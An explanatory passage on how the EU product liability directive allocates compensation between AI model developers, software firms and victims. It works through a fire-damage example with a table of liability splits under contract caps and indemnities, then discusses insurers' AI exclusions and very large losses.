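The EU directive forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, and member states may not cap it by law. But national law largely governs how companies recover compensation from each other. The directive allows a company that builds a small supplier's software into its product to waive, by contract, its right to recover compensation from that supplier. It does not guarantee large model developers the same protection, so national law determines whether a cap or waiver in their favour is valid.

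Suppose a court finds the model's developer 60% responsible for the €300,000 fire damage and the software firm 40%. The guest sues the software firm first.

| Situation | Software firm finally pays | Model developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The contract has no special terms | €120,000 | €180,000 |
| The contract caps the developer's liability at €24,000, a year's fees | €276,000 | €24,000 |
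| The developer has promised a full indemnity | €0 | €300,000 |
| The cap applies, but the firm goes bankrupt after paying €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |

In the last row, the guest collects the remaining €200,000 directly from the developer, because the cap binds only the software firm. A cap therefore protects a large developer less than it seems to, since injured people will look for a company that can pay. Where the directive does not apply, as with a wrongly refused loan, the victim may have no claim against the developer. The cap then leaves the system builder or deployer with most of the cost.

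### When insurance does not cover the loss

The software firm may have insurance for its €276,000. Traditional liability policies often did not mention AI, so they could cover such a loss even if the insurer had not planned for it. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

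Some insurers worry that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once, whereas fires and car accidents mostly happen independently. But others at Lloyd's of London began selling cover in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the new risks under the directive, including liability for lost data and psychological injury, and any indemnities they have promised to others.

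A company whose insurance excludes AI-related harm pays for that harm from its own assets. If these run out, the victim can turn to any other company that is jointly liable, and bears whatever loss remains. Even a rich developer may not have enough to cover a very large accident. If a model caused €10 billion of harm and the liable companies had €2 billion in assets and insurance between them, victims would receive about 20 cents for every euro lost. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.
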